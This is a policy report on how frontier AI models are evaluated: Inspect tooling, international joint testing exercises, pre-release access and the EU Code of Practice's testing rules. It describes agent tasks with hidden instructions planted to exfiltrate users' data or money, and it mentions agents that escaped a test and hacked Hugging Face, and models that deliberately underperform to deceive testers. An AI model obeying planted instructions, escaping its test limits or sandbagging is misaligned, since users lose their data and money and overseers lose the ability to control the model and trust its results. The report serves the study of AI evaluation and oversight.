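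On 8 May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. Authors now keep the code themselves and list it in a register, where each entry points to a fixed version. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that the collection had outgrown a single package, in which one test's software requirements could conflict with another's. Installing each test separately avoids these conflicts, and the fixed version makes it easier for two users to run the same code.

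The trade-off is less central control over quality. Most of the checks on a new entry only give users information about how reliable it is and do not block it. The maintainers say they may introduce minimum standards for joining the register. Responsibility for the collection has also moved. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the package released in November, names the London nonprofit Generality Labs as its maintainer.

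### The Engineering Playbook

Testing frontier models at scale requires more than a library for writing tests. In June 2026, UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the other equipment and working methods it had developed over two years. *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* divides the work into five layers.

"Evaluate" is the testing framework, and "Isolate" covers the sandboxes. "Connect" sits between researchers and model providers so that an organisation can audit the researchers' model calls and control their cost. "Run" is the platform researchers work on, including its machines, data and computing power. "Scale" covers hosting the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a supercomputer.

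The first two layers build on tools AISI had already released. The other three add knowledge that testing teams rarely write down and often have to develop from scratch. AISI wants other organisations to be able to use the playbook as a plan for "building their own AISI". This could increase the number of bodies that can test a frontier model, which would matter to any government that didn't want to depend on providers' own results. But the five layers concern how to run evaluations, so a new institute would still have to decide which threats to test for and which results should cause concern.

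### Who uses Inspect

The best-documented case is Apollo Research, an external evaluator that specialises in scheming. It had run tens of thousands of samples with its own framework. In November 2024, after a three-month trial, it announced that it would build all new evaluations in Inspect. According to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo would have less control over the design, would wait longer for new features and might need weeks to convert its existing tests. But it had found it "quite painful" to move its evaluations into its partners' frameworks, and it hoped that a common one would end this.

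AISI later cited Apollo's decision to use Inspect as evidence of what the software offers, and quoted Apollo's remark about features that would have taken months to build. In the original post, Apollo was referring to features it expected Inspect to add, such as secure sandboxes for agents. Apollo chose Inspect partly because it trusted the developers, who sometimes delivered a feature the morning after Apollo asked for it.

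METR, another external evaluator, has built its own testing platform on Inspect. One of its staff calls the software "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations in a statement that UK AISI published with the playbook. UK AISI also says that it helped CAISI, a government body, adopt the sandboxing tools, and that other government institutions, which it does not name, use Inspect. Much of this evidence comes from Inspect's makers, although METR's and Apollo's own statements support it.

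There is less evidence about providers' use of Inspect. According to Allaire, frontier AI companies had contributed to Inspect by late 2024, but he did not name them. UK AISI's list of Inspect extensions includes Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests hypotheses about a model's alignment. Inspect Evals also includes several dangerous-capability tests that Google DeepMind designed. So some providers' staff build on Inspect, and other people can use it to run some of Google DeepMind's tests, but this does not show that any provider uses Inspect for the tests on which it bases release decisions.

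Singapore released a comparable open-source toolkit, Project Moonshot, in the same month as Inspect. It combines benchmarks and red-teaming, and is mainly for companies that want to check applications they have built on a language model. Inspect focuses more on agents and sandboxes, which evaluators need to test what a frontier model can do. As with Inspect, Moonshot's users choose which tests to run.

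### Why common software does not make a common test

Evaluators A and B, who reached opposite conclusions about the same model, could both have used Inspect. The software would have run both tests correctly and produced an accurate log of each.

Using Inspect would, however, make it much easier to find out why A and B disagreed. A third evaluator with both sets of code could run A's test with B's budget, then with B's tools, and see which change affected the score. If A and B had each written their own software, somebody would first have to convert one test into the other's format, which could introduce errors. Inspect can also run a set of tests on several models with the same settings, which makes comparisons between models more reliable as long as one evaluator runs them all.

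The logs would also help a regulator judge how much effort went into elicitation. A log records the budget, the tools and each step the model took, so a reader can see whether the model was still making progress when the evaluator stopped it.

Inspect saves the logs in the user's own folder, and the user decides whether to share them. A provider that repeated a test could therefore show the regulator only the most favourable log. To prevent this, the regulator would need a record of every run and the right to see it. That record could perhaps come from the kind of system that the playbook describes for auditing calls to models.

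Two evaluators running a common test would have to agree on the tasks, agent, limits, grader and threshold, and keep them fixed. Inspect would make this easier, because one file of code can hold everything except the threshold. AISI has called one Inspect extension "a new standard" for cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber* describes a standard way of building and running these evaluations, which saves teams from rewriting the same setup code but does not require anyone to use a particular target.

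Fixing every setting could also lead to unequal elicitation, because an agent that works well with one provider's model may work badly with another's. To measure the most that each model can do, an evaluator has to adapt the agent to the model, and the tests are then no longer identical.

Shared code can still make tests more similar without a formal agreement. An AISI researcher quoted by Arcadia Impact says that CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, on the one in Inspect Evals. The two governments' testers therefore started from the same code. CAISI was free to change it, and the users who gave Arcadia feedback wanted the scorers, solvers and sandboxes to be easier to modify.

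## How far have governments' testing institutes agreed on common tests?

Besides reusing each other's code, governments could agree on common tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Each takes part through a testing institute or a similar government body, which for the EU is the AI Office.

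The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from the name and refocused on the science of evaluation. Their reasons for taking part differ. The American aims include promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence, according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a statement from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. AISI, which coordinates the Network in 2026, puts more weight on public trust in AI and its adoption. Governments with different aims may find it easier to agree on how to measure a model than on which results should worry them.

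### The joint testing exercises

Members of the Network have tested models together three times. The first exercise took place in San Francisco in November 2024 and the second in Paris in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The Network published the results of the third when it met in Vancouver in July 2025. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could have a large effect on results.

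The third exercise was the largest, and the first to focus on agents. Every member except the US took part. The institutes were more interested in learning how to test agents than in how the models performed, so they did not name the models. They split the work into two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

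Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Nearly all the tasks came from seven public datasets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. The agents used simulated tools, so a harmful action had no real effect.

In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. The agent had to resist that instruction without refusing the original request. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

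The larger model, which has private weights, passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller, open-weight model averaged 23%. In the previous exercise, which tested chat conversations, the best results reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison only suggests that agents are harder to make safe.

These pass rates also mix safety with competence. About 30% of harmless tasks in English failed because the agent could not operate its tools. Incompetence could also make a model look safe. Canada's analysts found that both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and suspected that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi. They expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. France's analysts recommended examining the pass rate for each type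 of task separately, because a single overall figure is hard to interpret.

Language changed some results completely. One task told the agent to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and ask a customer to change a mobile-money PIN through a fake link. Both models refused in English and complied in Telugu.

The institutes also compared human scoring with scoring by two other models. Staff graded the responses without seeing the models' grades. On average, the larger judge model disagreed with staff in 23% of cases about whether the agent had passed, and the smaller one in 28%. Both judges tended to be more lenient than the humans. They classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another case, a judge noted that the agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal". Because most of the disagreements went in this direction,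 an institute that used a judge model would usually report a safer agent than one that used people.

The human graders did not always agree with each other either. They had to decide, for instance, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. The summary figures also differ. The larger model's pass rate in English is 57% in Canada's analysis and 60% in France's, with no explanation of the difference.

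### How settings changed the cyber results

The UK led the cybersecurity strand. AISI, the AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse them. The testers gave two open models, labelled E and F, the 40 capture-the-flag tasks in the Cybench benchmark and 79 generally easier ones in Intercode. The US did not take part, but the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench.

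The three institutes first agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and access to a command line and Python. They also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.7. They then changed one setting at a time.

| Change | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench instead of Intercode | Success falls from 67.5% to 10.5% | Success falls from 56.5% to 8.2% |
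| Prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning (Intercode) | 67.5% to 62.0% | 56.5% to 55.6% |
| Prompt also includes a worked example (Intercode) | 67.5% to 62.8% | 56.5% to 50.8% |
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 (Intercode) | Average score falls by 39% | Little effect |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no gain | Almost no gain (Intercode only) |
| Python tool removed (Intercode) | Token use rises about 13-fold | Token use rises about 120-fold |
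| Failed attempts with signs of a software fault (Intercode) | 13% | 40% |

The institutes made the first three comparisons at a temperature of 1.0. A statistical analysis of all the runs showed no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing a tool. Without the Python tool, the models usually ran Python from the command line instead, which used many more tokens.

The choice of benchmark affected the scores far more than any setting did. Two institutes could therefore agree on every setting in the table and still get very different scores if they chose different benchmarks.

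Even when the institutes agreed on a setting, test conditions could still differ. Both models ran at the same temperatures, but Model F had two further settings that excluded unlikely words and Model E did not. Seah and colleagues think this explains why Model F was less sensitive to temperature. In their list of key findings, they reverse the two models and report that Model F's accuracy declined, which contradicts their results section.

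The number of attempts mattered because the models were inconsistent. Model F had both successful and failed attempts on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model E did on 39. If one success in ten attempts counted as a pass, the models would pass all of these tasks. Running ten attempts instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty in the average.

The joint exercise's result on token limits is now out of date. Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself, and a larger budget did not help. Model F rarely ran out of tokens, partly because the agent could give up, and did so in about 40% of its failures. Newer models use large budgets much better. Those in McFadyen and colleagues' capture-the-flag tests were still improving at 20 times the joint exercise's limit.

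Some failures had little to do with the models' ability. The instructions for one Intercode task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that the test environment could not reach, and both models failed it in all ten attempts. The institutes used a language model to scan the transcripts, and it flagged internet failures in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest Intercode tasks and in very few of the easy ones. Such scans make mistakes, and a more capable model might have found a way around the faults. But the setup may have made some tasks seem harder than they were, and an institute whose test environment had internet access could have reported higher scores for the same models.

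The strand produced three suggestions: tuning the settings for each model on a few sample tasks, setting the token limit beyond the point where more tokens help, and checking that every task can be solved. If evaluators follow the first suggestion, two models will often run under different settings, so a common test would need a common procedure for choosing them.

### What the members have agreed in writing

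The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of consensus that the Network published in February 2026. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, and match the amount of elicitation to that purpose. Evaluators should also describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report each evaluation separately, and include estimates of uncertainty. They should check the quality of their results, consider different languages and cultures, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

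In discussions with industry, participants did not settle whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Whether to do so is the first decision in specifying a dangerous-capability evaluation. The participants also left open what evaluators should prioritise when resources are short and how much information they should share.

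The US had published more detailed advice two weeks earlier. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI wrote for companies and outside evaluators. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. The practices are voluntary and apply only to tests that a computer can run and score. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version. In July the Network was still citing the initial draft.

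The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, that month, when members met in Seoul. It builds on the NIST draft and is meant for third-party evaluators. It advises always using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but says prompts and settings can differ if the goal is to find the most each model can do.

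That freedom creates a risk of overfitting, in which evaluators adjust the prompts to suit the particular test questions. The guidance therefore recommends keeping the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for the final score. It suggests starting with 70–80% of tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the score. On a test as small as Cybench, that would leave only 8 to 12 tasks for the final score, and each would move it by 8 to 13 percentage points. According to the guidance, these percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of tasks matters more.

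Evaluators should also record which settings they tried and discarded, whether the safeguards were on, and what the model did in each run. The glossary describes preregistration, in which researchers agree on their approach before collecting data, as best practice for AI evaluations. Both practices would make selective reporting harder, but the guidance is not binding and does not specify who should receive the records.

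The guidance is for evaluators who use existing tests, and it does not explain how to build new ones or interpret results. It also excludes agent tasks, red-teaming and uplift studies. Question sets are the only main kind of dangerous-capability test it fully covers, although many of its practices would also suit tests of agents. The members plan to cover agents in later guidance.

| Document | Agreement on method | Agreement on tasks | Agreement on thresholds |
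|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the third joint exercise, July 2025 | Three suggested practices for testing agents | Shared benchmarks, for this exercise only | None |
| NIST AI 800-2, draft of January 2026 (US only) | Detailed voluntary practices for automated benchmarks | None: the evaluator chooses | None |
| Consensus areas, February 2026 | Eight general principles | None: the role of risk models is still open | None |
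| Network guidance, July 2026 | Detailed practices for third-party evaluators | None: the evaluator chooses | None: interpretation is out of scope |

Evaluators A and B could both have followed all this advice and still got different results. Each would have had to state which attacker the test represented and publish the budget and number of attempts, so a reader could have seen why the results differed. But the documents would not have required A and B to choose the same target or count success in the same way.

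Individual members have gone a little further. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's institute advises evaluators to first establish which decision their work will inform and what results would change the next step. This is close to setting a threshold in advance, but each evaluator would still set its own.

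Two of the ten members, AISI and CAISI, have also gone beyond shared advice by choosing the tests for Kimi K3 together. That choice covered one model and did not commit either institute to using the same tests on the next one.

### Testing before release

Outside these joint projects, AISI and CAISI each choose their own evaluations, and they may keep some of the tasks secret. A provider that agrees to take part gives the institute access to a model before launch. The institute can tell the provider what it found, but the provider decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

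Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. But they point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the companies' goodwill. Without that power, AISI can't require a provider to pass a test before release either.

AISI's access became uncertain in the autumn of 2026. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not be able to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites reports in The Telegraph that the White House blocked British officials from testing advanced American models, then reversed the decision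 in October. Britain's ability to test these models therefore depends on the US government as well as the companies.

A British parliamentary committee has questioned whether voluntary access is enough. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a later letter from the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asks the minister for AI whether the companies' voluntary commitments are still sufficient or whether the government is considering legal requirements. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, says that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes to develop practices with industry that could later inform formal standards.

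The American system is also voluntary, though some bills would give agencies compulsory powers. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) describes a presidential order that asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release. The administration settled the details of tests of models' hacking ability in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official who announced the tests did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results.

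These tests could have become a common suite for American providers, at least for cyber risks. But outsiders could not tell whether every company would face the same tasks or what score would cause concern. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had still not published the framework. At the end of that month, President Trump announced a further safety pact with AI companies. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) describes this pact as voluntary too.

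By October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the administration decided to call AI "Super Intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

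The US centre had no permanent leader by then and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Nine months earlier, the US and the other Network members had agreed that evaluators should explain their methods and choices. The Network cannot make its members follow such a principle.

### Open methods and secret tasks

In a post called "What information should AI evaluators share?", which the AI Security Institute summarises, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about the purpose and method of an evaluation, because this builds trust and lets others compare results. It recommends withholding only sensitive details, such as datasets on CBRN or cyber risks and successful ways of bypassing a model's safeguards, an approach it calls "selective disclosure".

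There are two reasons for withholding these details. The first is misuse, because a detailed set of tasks and answers about making a biological weapon could help someone make one. The second is contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test during training, so its score no longer reflects its ability on new tasks. According to the Network's guidance, keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk.

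Contamination usually raises the score on an ordinary benchmark, but a provider benefits from a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, so it could use knowledge of the tasks to train its model to refuse or fail them. A fixed test can therefore become worse at detecting dangerous capabilities once providers know it, and keeping it secret is one way to slow that decline.

NIST has begun to use secret tasks more systematically. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that interpret both images and text. Developers can know that such a test exists and what it measures, but they cannot prepare for specific questions.

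Selective disclosure would require more openness than the White House had offered by September, when even its test methods were secret. Outsiders could ask whether the threat scenario was sensible, whether the token budget was large enough and whether the score was compared with a suitable human baseline, but they still couldn't check the tasks themselves. The analysts in the joint exercise could trace failures to a wrong file name because they had the tasks and the transcripts. If a secret test contained the same mistake, a reader of the published results would see only a lower score and might conclude that the model was safer than it was.

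Institutes could reduce this problem by checking each other's secret tests. The Network would be a natural place to do so, but its third exercise relied almost entirely on public benchmarks. The exercise showed that nine members could run and analyse tests together, but not whether they would share their secret tests with each other.

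## What does the EU Code of Practice let providers decide?

Unlike the International Network's guidance, the EU's AI Act is legally binding. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Systemic risk means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* gives the full text. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 55 unchanged.

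The article doesn't name the "standardised protocols and tools" it refers to. Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, doesn't name a protocol or tool for evaluations either. It gives examples of methods, such as question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies, and the provider chooses among them.

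The chapter gives a concrete list of security measures but no equivalent list of tests for evaluations. The security measures include 256-bit encryption of a model's unreleased parameters and checks at least every six months on who can access them. A provider may replace these measures with others that achieve the same objective.

Following the Code is voluntary and does not conclusively prove compliance. But according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission therefore accepts that a provider can meet Article 55 even if it runs none of the same tests as any other provider.

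### The risks and the scenarios

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce the risks of its models. Before it places a model on the EU market, it must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. Appendix 1.4 lists four risks that every signatory must include: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

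This list is the firmest limit on a provider's choice. Companies' own safety policies cover manipulation less often than the other risks on it, but a signatory can't leave manipulation out. Signatories must also look for further systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

For each risk, the provider then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. The Code requires "appropriate" scenarios but lets the provider decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. Evaluators A and B, who had different attackers in mind, could each start from a scenario that complies with the Code.

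Signatories can compare their approaches in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that members discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios and considered combining companies' forecasts of when models will reach higher levels of risk.

### How the provider must test

Measure 3.2 commits signatories to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" with methods appropriate for the model and the risk. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour they did not expect. Appendix 3 sets out the quality requirements.

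Appendix 3.1 requires rigour, which has three parts. Internal validity means the results are accurate within the test. A provider can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs and proof that the test questions were not in the training data. External validity means the results are a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A provider may use public tools such as Inspect to help demonstrate reproducibility, though the Code doesn't mention Inspect.

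These requirements would rule out some bad tests, such as one that gives the model the wrong file name, but they do not determine which of two sound tests to use. For example, a provider could run either Intercode or Cybench rigorously, and the third joint exercise reported very different scores on the two.

Under Appendix 3.2, providers must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately performing badly. The Code suggests adjusting the computing time, the tools, the prompts and the software around the model, and giving the model extra training. At a minimum, the testers must be as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the provider's scenario would be, and they must give the model tools equivalent to those it will have in use.

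Under Appendix 3.3, a provider that relies on safeguards to keep a risk acceptable must also test those safeguards, including against attempts to get around them. The more its decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the test must be.

Appendix 3.4 covers evaluators' qualifications and the access and support they need. A suitable evaluator might have a relevant PhD, have developed a widely used evaluation method, or have three years' experience in the field. The team must have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It also needs engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. A score like Claude Fable 5's 0%, which it received because it refused every challenge, would therefore not be enough.

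The team must also have time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, which is one of the few numbers in the appendix. It requires "adequate" computing budgets but gives no figure for tokens or attempts. Appendix 3.5 normally requires external evaluators to test the model too.

### The provider's own thresholds

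The provider also decides how much risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it defines "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four risks, explains how it will use them to make that judgment, and justifies its approach. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do. The model must not yet have reached at least one tier, so a provider whose model reaches the top tier has to define a higher one.

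Companies were already working in roughly this way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, and every policy METR studied for its original 2024 report used capability thresholds. The Code turns this practice into a commitment but doesn't standardize the thresholds. One provider could require stronger safeguards once a model can take over a small, weakly defended network, while another waits until the model can take over a well-defended one.

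Providers must add a safety margin when they apply their tiers, but the Code doesn't specify how large it must be. The margin must allow for under-elicitation, abilities the model gains after the assessment, and safeguards that fail. Providers must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but they may do so in words such as "moderate". The Code therefore doesn't require the numerical risk limits that Bengio and colleagues found missing from providers' policies.

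If the provider judges the risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to take steps such as holding the model back, restricting it or adding safeguards, and then to assess the risk again. The provider may proceed only once it finds the risk acceptable.

Some companies' frameworks contain a "marginal-risk" clause on what the company may do if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Without a strict limit, a provider could loosen its threshold because a competitor acted recklessly.

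A signatory must send the AI Office its Framework within five business days of finalising it, but does not need the office's approval for its tiers or tests. In this respect, the Code gives AI providers more freedom than the Basel II rules gave banks, which needed their supervisors' approval for each risk model. A signatory may also change its tiers later if it records how and why.

### What the Model Report must contain

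Providers must explain their choices, mainly in a Model Report, which they must give the AI Office by the time they place the model on the market. If the AI Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it submits an interim version without delay.

Under Measure 7.2, a provider that decides to proceed must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe its safety margins. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions comes about, the provider has to update the report, which gives the AI Office something to check later. The provider must also explain how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

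Measure 7.3 requires the provider to report all results of evaluations that are relevant to understanding the risks. For these evaluations, the provider describes the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's abilities. Where applicable, it compares the scores with human baselines and across model versions and test settings. A reader of such a report could see most of the choices on which Evaluator A and Evaluator B differed.

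A provider that reported only its favourable runs would break its commitment under the Code. But the Code does not require providers to register their tests in advance, so the AI Office might not know that the other runs took place. Providers must still keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after release and hand it over on request.

The provider must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In a test of an agent, a sample could be the full record of one attempt. The provider must also include any other record that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and supply a larger random set of samples if the AI Office asks for one.

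Five samples are enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. If a share f of the records contains a fault, the chance that five random records include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)⁵. In the joint exercise, 13% of one model's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of the other's showed signs of a software fault. Five random records of those failures would include at least one such case about 50% of the time for the first model and 92% for the second, though someone would still have to recognise the fault.

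The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information.

### The lighter path for "similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 reduces the burden for a model that is no more dangerous than one already in use. The provider compares the new model with a "safe reference model". This can be a model that has been through the Code's full assessment, or one that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. In either case, the provider must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

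The new model qualifies for a given risk if three conditions hold. First, the provider foresees no materially different way the new model could cause harm. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. Third, the provider knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A provider does not need external evaluators for a risk if its model meets the conditions for that risk. If the model meets the conditions for every identified risk, the provider also does not have to update the Model Report every six months. The provider must still file a Model Report that explains why the model meets the conditions.

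The lighter path makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, and it resembles the common practice of ending tests early when a new model scores below an older one. But it depends heavily on the benchmarks, which the provider selects. The new model must not score higher on any of them, so each extra benchmark makes it harder to qualify, and the provider has a reason to run few. A benchmark can also be so easy that both models answer nearly every question correctly, and their scores will then match even if one is much more capable. The requirement that the benchmarks be at least state of the art should exclude the worst cases.

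Small increases in capability could add up too. Providers may disregard a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk. The Code does not make clear whether a model that qualified for the lighter path can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, five successive models that each scored two points higher than the last would be ten points above the original. The provider must include a safety margin for uncertainty in the comparison, but again chooses its size.

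### Who makes each decision

| Decision | Who makes it under the Code | What limits the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The Code names four, and the provider identifies any others | The provider can't leave out any of the four |
| Threat scenario | Provider | Number and detail must be "appropriate" |
| Tasks and type of test | Provider | At least state of the art, suited to the risk, with some open-ended testing |
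| Model version | Provider | Must cover the most advanced and widely used versions, and those with few or no safeguards |
| Elicitation | Provider | At least state of the art, and at least equal to the attackers in the scenario |
| Staff, time and computing budget | Provider | Qualified staff, "adequate" resources, 20 business days as a guide |
| Human baseline | Provider | Must report the comparison where one applies |
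| Scoring | Provider | Must be rigorous and described in the Model Report |
| Threshold | Provider | Measurable tiers, a safety margin and a written justification |
| Consequence | Provider | May not proceed while it judges the risk unacceptable |

### How much "at least state of the art" constrains a provider

The phrase "at least state of the art" is the main limit on how a provider tests. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever methods providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at the time. METR (2025) reads the term as requiring developers to meet and exceed best practice.

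Under this definition, copying what other companies do is not enough. A better method published by a testing institute or a university can raise the standard for every signatory. A provider may also have to update the Model Report for a model already on the market if better evaluation methods materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

The standard constrains providers most where researchers have published clear evidence. Given AISI's results on token budgets, a provider that stopped a test like The Last Ones at 10 million tokens would struggle to argue that it had minimised under-elicitation. Arguing that real attackers have little money would be a weak defence, because matching those attackers is only the minimum requirement.

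The requirement to use state-of-the-art evaluations constrains providers less where experts disagree or where the best methods are secret. A provider that relies on question sets and red-teaming instead of a costly uplift study could argue that these methods are the state of the art for a routine release. If companies and testing institutes keep their strongest tests private, a regulator has no public standard to hold a provider to.

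The Code requires evaluations, elicitation and risk modelling to be at least state of the art, but scenarios, tiers and safety margins need only be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. The Framework that contains the tiers must be state of the art as a whole, so the AI Office could perhaps object to a very lax tier. Still, the Code sets stricter requirements for how well a provider tests than for what results the provider may tolerate.

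A provider may use a less advanced testing method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, also favour recognising more efficient methods that achieve equal or better safety.

### Why the drafters chose this design

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting, which began in July 2024. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The experts explained their reasoning most fully in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

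One reason was that the drafters wanted the Code to suit models that did not exist yet, so they preferred to refer to sources that others keep up to date, such as incident databases and technical standards. A list of named benchmarks would have gone out of date quickly, as AISI's hardest cyber range did once GPT-6 Astra could solve it.

The drafters also aimed to make the measures robust against "any attempts of circumvention", partly by avoiding unnecessary proxy metrics, which left Europe's old car-emissions test vulnerable to gaming. Letting companies design the measure carries the risk seen at the German banks, and the Code relies on documentation and supervision to limit that risk.

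The drafters also wanted providers to compete at improving the science of testing these models, because nobody yet knew the best way to do it. They assumed that few companies would be involved. The chairs and vice-chairs put the number at 5 to 15 in a statement published with the final text. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that statement. The AI Office can read individual justifications from 15 providers much more easily than from 100. The chairs warned that the number could grow, because the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and hundreds of models may soon pass that mark.

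The law also limited the Code, which can help providers meet the Act's obligations but can't add new ones. The chairs mention "challenging legal constraints" without listing them. These limits can't fully explain why the Code has no common protocol, however, since Article 55 of the Act refers to standardised protocols.

Earlier drafts contained more items to check. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, attached key performance indicators to its measures. One in the copyright section was whether a provider had named a contact for complaints. The third draft, from March 2025, dropped the indicators and strengthened the reporting duties instead. It had 16 commitments on safety and security, while the final chapter has ten.

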